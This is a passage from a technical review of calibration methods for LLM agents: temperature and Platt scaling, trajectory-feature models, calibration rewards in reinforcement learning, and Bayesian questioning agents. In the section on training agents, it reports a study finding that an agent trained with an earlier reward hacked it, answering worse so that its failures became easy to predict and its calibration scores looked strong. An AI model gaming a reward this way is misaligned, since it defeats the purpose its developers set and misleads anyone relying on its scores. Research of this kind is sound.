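Before scaling, the average confidence was about 0.79 on both hard sets. Lowering it to 0.53 takes a temperature of about 10. With success rates this low, log loss should keep falling as the temperature rises, so the search probably stopped too early. A higher temperature would have brought both Brier scores closer to 0.25.

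Cross-validation may explain why AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.628 on Humanity's Last Exam, even though rescaling with one temperature can't change a ranking. Each fold has its own fitted temperature, so pooling the folds can change the order of tasks from different folds. For example, a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.67 at T = 2, while a confidence of 0.90 in another fold becomes 0.55 at T = 10. This could not have happened if every fold had stopped at the same maximum temperature, but a search that ran out of steps would leave a different temperature in each. The increase is therefore not evidence that scaling added information, and it is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.04 with only 50 successes.

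The 0.5 limit doesn't matter on SimpleQA, where the agent was right more than three quarters of the time. Scaling had less effect there because it had less error to remove. The Brier score after scaling was 0.178, still no better than the roughly 0.17 that a constant forecast at the estimated success rate would get.

### Using the whole trajectory

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which computes 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a finished trajectory:

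- **Changes between steps (19 features)**, such as how much the average token probability rose or fell from the first step to the last.
- **The first and last steps (14 features)**, such as how evenly confidence was spread over the tokens in each.
- **Steadiness (10 features)**, such as how much token probabilities varied within a step.
- **Length (5 features)**, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

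A logistic model then turns the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a confidence:

confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b).

This has the same form as Platt scaling, but with 48 weighted input features instead of one. With only a few hundred labelled trajectories, 48 weights could easily fit chance patterns, so the training penalizes large weights. One version keeps all 48 features. A reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which left about 8 features on Humanity's Last Exam and 23 on GPQA.

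The reduced version had ECEs of 0.068 on SimpleQA, 0.102 on GPQA and 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam, all lower than those of temperature scaling. The researchers chose the penalty strength from 15 candidates using scores averaged over the same five folds, which may make these results look slightly better than they would be on new tasks.

They also compared their method with neural networks that read the sequence of token probabilities directly. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 training examples, the logistic model had a lower average error and varied much less between runs. This is useful in practice because every training example requires running and grading an agent. The method doesn't work with Claude, because its interface doesn't provide token probabilities.

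### How much of the improvement comes from the intercept?

The comparison with temperature scaling doesn't isolate the effect of the logistic model's extra information about each trajectory, because the model also has an intercept b, which lets its confidences fall below 0.5. A constant forecast at the base rate shows how much the intercept could achieve alone, since Platt scaling can produce that forecast by setting its slope to zero.

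The table compares Brier scores. The constant forecast uses the estimated success rates, so its scores are approximate.

| Questions | Last-step confidence, temperature-scaled | Constant forecast | Trajectory features, reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.178 | 0.17 | 0.140 |
| GPQA without options | 0.258 | 0.24 | 0.213 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.09 | 0.090 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, forecasts based on the trajectory features scored about the same as a constant forecast of 0.10. The improvement over temperature scaling, from 0.278 to 0.090, could therefore come entirely from the intercept. On GPQA, a constant forecast would give about two fifths of the improvement, and the rest requires information about individual trajectories. On SimpleQA, nearly all of the improvement requires that information.

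AUROC followed a similar pattern. Compared with the unscaled last-step confidence, the reduced version raised AUROC from 0.614 to 0.706 on GPQA and from 0.699 to 0.752 on SimpleQA, but only from 0.604 to 0.644 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly answered a question about the frequency of the last note in a German folk song. Its last-step confidence was 0.973, which their method lowered to 0.052. Nine in ten answers on that exam were wrong, so assigning every answer a confidence of about 0.10, regardless of the question, would have achieved most of that reduction.

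The paper doesn't test Platt scaling of the last-step confidence, which is the comparison most needed here. Platt scaling would fit two parameters instead of 49. If it matched the trajectory features on Humanity's Last Exam but did worse on GPQA, that would separate the benefit of the intercept from that of the features.

In another experiment, the researchers pooled 3,446 trajectories from seven datasets. All the features together reached an AUROC of 0.843, much higher than on most of the individual datasets. But some datasets are much easier than others, so a forecast based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.81, with success rates estimated as before. The five length features alone reached 0.783, which resembles Hathidara's finding that step number and output length predict success surprisingly well.

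### Applying a correction to different tasks

A developer may want to fit a correction on tasks that are easy to grade and use it on others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works for their method by training it on one dataset and applying it unchanged to another. The table gives results for the reduced version.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE when trained on the test dataset | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the test dataset |
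|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The method transferred well between some datasets and badly between others. In the last row, the correction trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, ranked the exam answers as well as one trained on the exam itself. But its confidences were far too high, and its ECE was worse than the 0.436 from temperature scaling fitted on the exam.

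A difference in success rates explains this failure more simply than the researchers' explanation, which is that multiple-choice and open-ended questions require different kinds of reasoning. The agent apparently got about 85% of the MMLU-Pro questions right and 10% of the exam questions, so an intercept suited to the first set would be much too high for the second. If so, refitting only the intercept on a small sample of exam answers should remove most of the ECE. It would not fully fix the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA, where the ranking also got worse.

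Fitted temperatures face the same problem. The estimates for the last-step confidence allow a rough calculation:

- **From GPQA to SimpleQA.** A temperature of 10 would lower the agent's confidence on SimpleQA to about 0.55, although it succeeds on about 78% of the questions. ECE would be around 0.23, more than twice the 0.101 it had without any correction.
- **From SimpleQA to GPQA.** If the agent was overconfident on SimpleQA, a temperature of about 1.5 would correct its average confidence there. On GPQA, this would lower confidence only from 0.79 to about 0.71, and ECE would still be about 0.3.
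- **From GPQA to Humanity's Last Exam.** The temperature would transfer almost perfectly, because both sets call for the highest temperature available. The confidence would be about 0.53 on both, and so much too high on the exam.

A temperature that transfers well is therefore not necessarily a good correction. These calculations use average confidences and estimated success rates, so the error sizes are approximate.

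Zhang and colleagues also trained their method on all seven datasets together and tested it on GAIA. On 165 tasks, the reduced version trained this way had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a reduced version trained on GAIA itself and 0.382 for the last-step confidence. But the version trained on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647).

The GAIA comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline. The agent's success rate there was apparently between 0.35 and 0.40, so a temperature of 10 fitted on GAIA would have given an ECE of roughly 0.13 to 0.17. The general correction's ECE of 0.118 is not much better, though it needs no GAIA labels. Its Brier score is no better than the 0.23 to 0.24 of a constant forecast at the base rate. The general correction thus seems to have made average confidence about right for GAIA, but it gave little useful information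 about which tasks would fail.

### A fixed temperature for search agents

Xuan and colleagues used temperature scaling as a baseline for search agents that state their confidence. They tested three small models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SimpleQA-verified, a checked selection of 1,000 factual questions. Scaling lowered ECE in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.025 to 0.072.

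The researchers set the temperature to 1.5 for every model and dataset instead of fitting it, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that temperature scaling barely helps agents. A temperature of 1.5 is a mild correction for agents this overconfident. It turns a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.88 and 0.90 into 0.81.

The paper doesn't specify which quantity the researchers divided by 1.5, but they probably rescaled the stated confidences after the agents had finished. Accuracy and AUROC were identical before and after scaling in all nine combinations, and generating new answers at a different sampling temperature would almost certainly have changed both.

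The table lists the published ECEs beside the value that ECE approaches at high temperature, which is the distance between 0.5 and the accuracy. Comparing the two shows how much a higher temperature could have lowered ECE. Stated confidences of exactly 0 or 1 would need a small adjustment before scaling. The last two columns show the effect of training the agents to report better confidences.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, no scaling | ECE, T = 1.5 | ECE if every confidence were 0.5 | ECE after training | AUROC before and after training |
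|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.07 | 0.303 | 0.600, 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 27.4% | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.23 | 0.286 | 0.599, 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA-verified | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.15 | 0.192 | 0.702, 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 61.1% | 0.363 | 0.311 | 0.11 | 0.238 | 0.563, 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 54.8% | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.05 | 0.326 | 0.551, 0.641 |
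| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA-verified | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.150 | 0.776, 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | Natural Questions | 45.7% | 0.452 | 0.380 | 0.04 | 0.272 | 0.634, 0.724 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 46.6% | 0.408 | 0.343 | 0.03 | 0.269 | 0.671, 0.740 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA-verified | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.254 | 0.08 | 0.106 | 0.874, 0.929 |

A high enough temperature would have given a lower ECE than T = 1.5 in every row. It would also have given a lower ECE than the specially trained agents, but its confidences would all be close to 0.5 and almost useless for finding mistakes. The baseline therefore shows that a mild fixed correction does little for a severely overconfident agent, but not how well a temperature fitted to the agent's own results would work.

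### Training agents to report better confidences

Xuan and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence q. They first tried a reward from earlier work:

reward = Y − λ(q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 1, an agent with a probability p of being right earns p² on average if it states its confidence honestly. It earns 0 if it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0. Trying is still worthwhile, but if p is 0.2, the average reward for an honest attempt is only 0.04.

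Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3% after training with this reward, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training. Its ECE of 0.091 and AUROC of 0.941 would look excellent if reported without the accuracy. An agent would get the same scores if it stated a confidence of 1 for every correct answer and about 12% of its wrong ones, and 0 for the rest. The researchers describe the result as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The agent's failures seem to have become easy to predict partly because it failed more often.

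Their own reward, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward, pays more for being right:

- a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²);
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q².

A correct answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, stating the true chance of success, p, still gives the highest average reward, which is now p + p². An attempt with a 20% chance of success then earns 0.24 on average, six times as much as before. If the two constants differ, the best confidence to state is no longer p.

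With this reward, the agents' accuracy held roughly steady or improved. Their ECE fell in all nine combinations, and AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.10. Rescaling stated confidences can't raise AUROC, so temperature scaling could not have produced that gain. Calibration also improved with a live web search and on mathematics with a code interpreter, though it was still poor on the hardest mathematics problems.

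Even after training, the agents' Brier scores were worse than 0.25 in all six combinations on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would have done better. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, ECE and the Brier score were almost identical on every dataset. This would happen if the agents nearly always stated a confidence of 0 or 1, because each mistake then adds the same amount to both measures.

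If that is what happened, temperature scaling can't correct these agents, because it leaves confidences of 0 and 1 unchanged. Histogram binning could, by replacing each confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. The published scores imply that Qwen2.5-3B was right on about 65% of the Natural Questions answers to which it gave a confidence of 1, and 26% of those to which it gave 0. Using these two rates as its confidences would lower its Brier score from 0.303 to about 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast. Training improved the agent's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration could then turn its 0s and 1s into usable probabilities.

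### Platt scaling for a coding agent

In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling, which includes an intercept, lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary patch reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. Prompting the model to look for bugs lowered ECE only to 0.30.

An ECE of 0.01 is suspiciously low for 100 tasks. The paper mentions no separate test tasks, so the researchers may have fitted and tested the correction on the same ones. In that case an ECE near zero would be almost guaranteed, because the reviews barely distinguish good patches from bad ones and the corrected confidences would all be close to the success rate of 35%. On 100 new tasks of the same difficulty, the ECE would more likely be around 0.05. That is still far below 0.30, so the main conclusion would hold.

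Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves AUROC at 0.58, which is not clearly better than chance. The corrected reviews would stop a user from trusting patches too much but would not show which patches to check. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that recalibration could replace any information the bug-finding prompt added for this model, though not for Gemini and Claude.

Temperature scaling would have helped GPT-5.2-Codex much less. With a base rate of 0.35, scaling could not have brought its ECE below 0.15 if all the reviews gave confidences above 0.5.

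The same paper shows why ECE before correction is a poor guide for choosing a confidence signal. The researchers combined the estimates from before and after each task in three ways. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the two gave the worst ECE, 0.44, but the best AUROC, 0.68. A developer who compared only ECEs would reject this combination, although Platt scaling could remove most of its miscalibration without changing how it ranks the patches. The advantage in AUROC may be due to chance, since only 35 of the 100 patches worked and this was the best of several methods.

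### A belief over a short list of answers

The 0.5 limit doesn't apply to an agent that, like a classifier, spreads its confidence over a list of possible answers. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes such an agent, which asks questions before choosing an answer. In one benchmark it questions up to five suspects to find a murderer, and in another it questions a patient and then chooses from a list of diagnoses.

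The agent first has a language model list the unknown factors that could affect the answer, each with a few possible values. For a patient with headaches, one factor might be whether the pain is acute, chronic or episodic. The model labels each value likely, neutral or unlikely, and a fixed rule turns these labels into probabilities. The agent then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats. Its belief in an answer a is

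belief(a) ∝ Σ over θ of π(θ) × P(a | θ₁) × … × P(a | θ_p),

where θ is one combination of values for the p factors and π(θ) is its current probability. The agent stops when its belief in one answer passes a threshold, or when it has used up its questions.

Temperature scaling would raise each answer's belief to the power 1/T and normalize the results. With five suspects, the top belief can fall as low as 0.2. In one experiment by Echarghaoui and colleagues, an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B identified the murderer in 46% of cases. Some value of T could lower its average belief in the leading suspect to 0.46 to match.

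The form of the belief also gives reason to expect both overconfidence and underconfidence that a temperature can correct. The formula multiplies the evidence from different factors as if each were new. Suppose three factors all reflect the same clue, which by itself would give one suspect a probability of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. Multiplying the three raises the leading suspect to 0.98, and a temperature of 3 would restore exactly 0.6. Underconfidence can occur when evidence is very strong, because the fixed rule limits how much a single label can count. In the paper's headache example, a value labelled likely gets only about four times the probability of one labelled unlikely. If a patient's answer practically settles the question, the agent's belief may remain too cautious, and a temperature below 1 would fit better.

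Scaling the belief after the conversation leaves the agent's questions and answer unchanged, but scaling it during the conversation changes when the belief passes the threshold, so the agent may ask more or fewer questions and reach a different answer. Even after the conversation, the evaluator has to decide what to calibrate, because the final answer comes from a separate call to the language model and may not be the option with the highest belief.

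In the third benchmark, the agent must explain a strange situation by asking yes-or-no questions. It can give any explanation in its own words, so there is no list of answers over which to compute a belief. Echarghaoui and colleagues instead use a stopping rule that checks whether the agent has become confident about enough of the separate factors. An evaluator who wanted a probability that the explanation is right would need a single success confidence from another source, and the 0.5 limit would apply to that confidence too.
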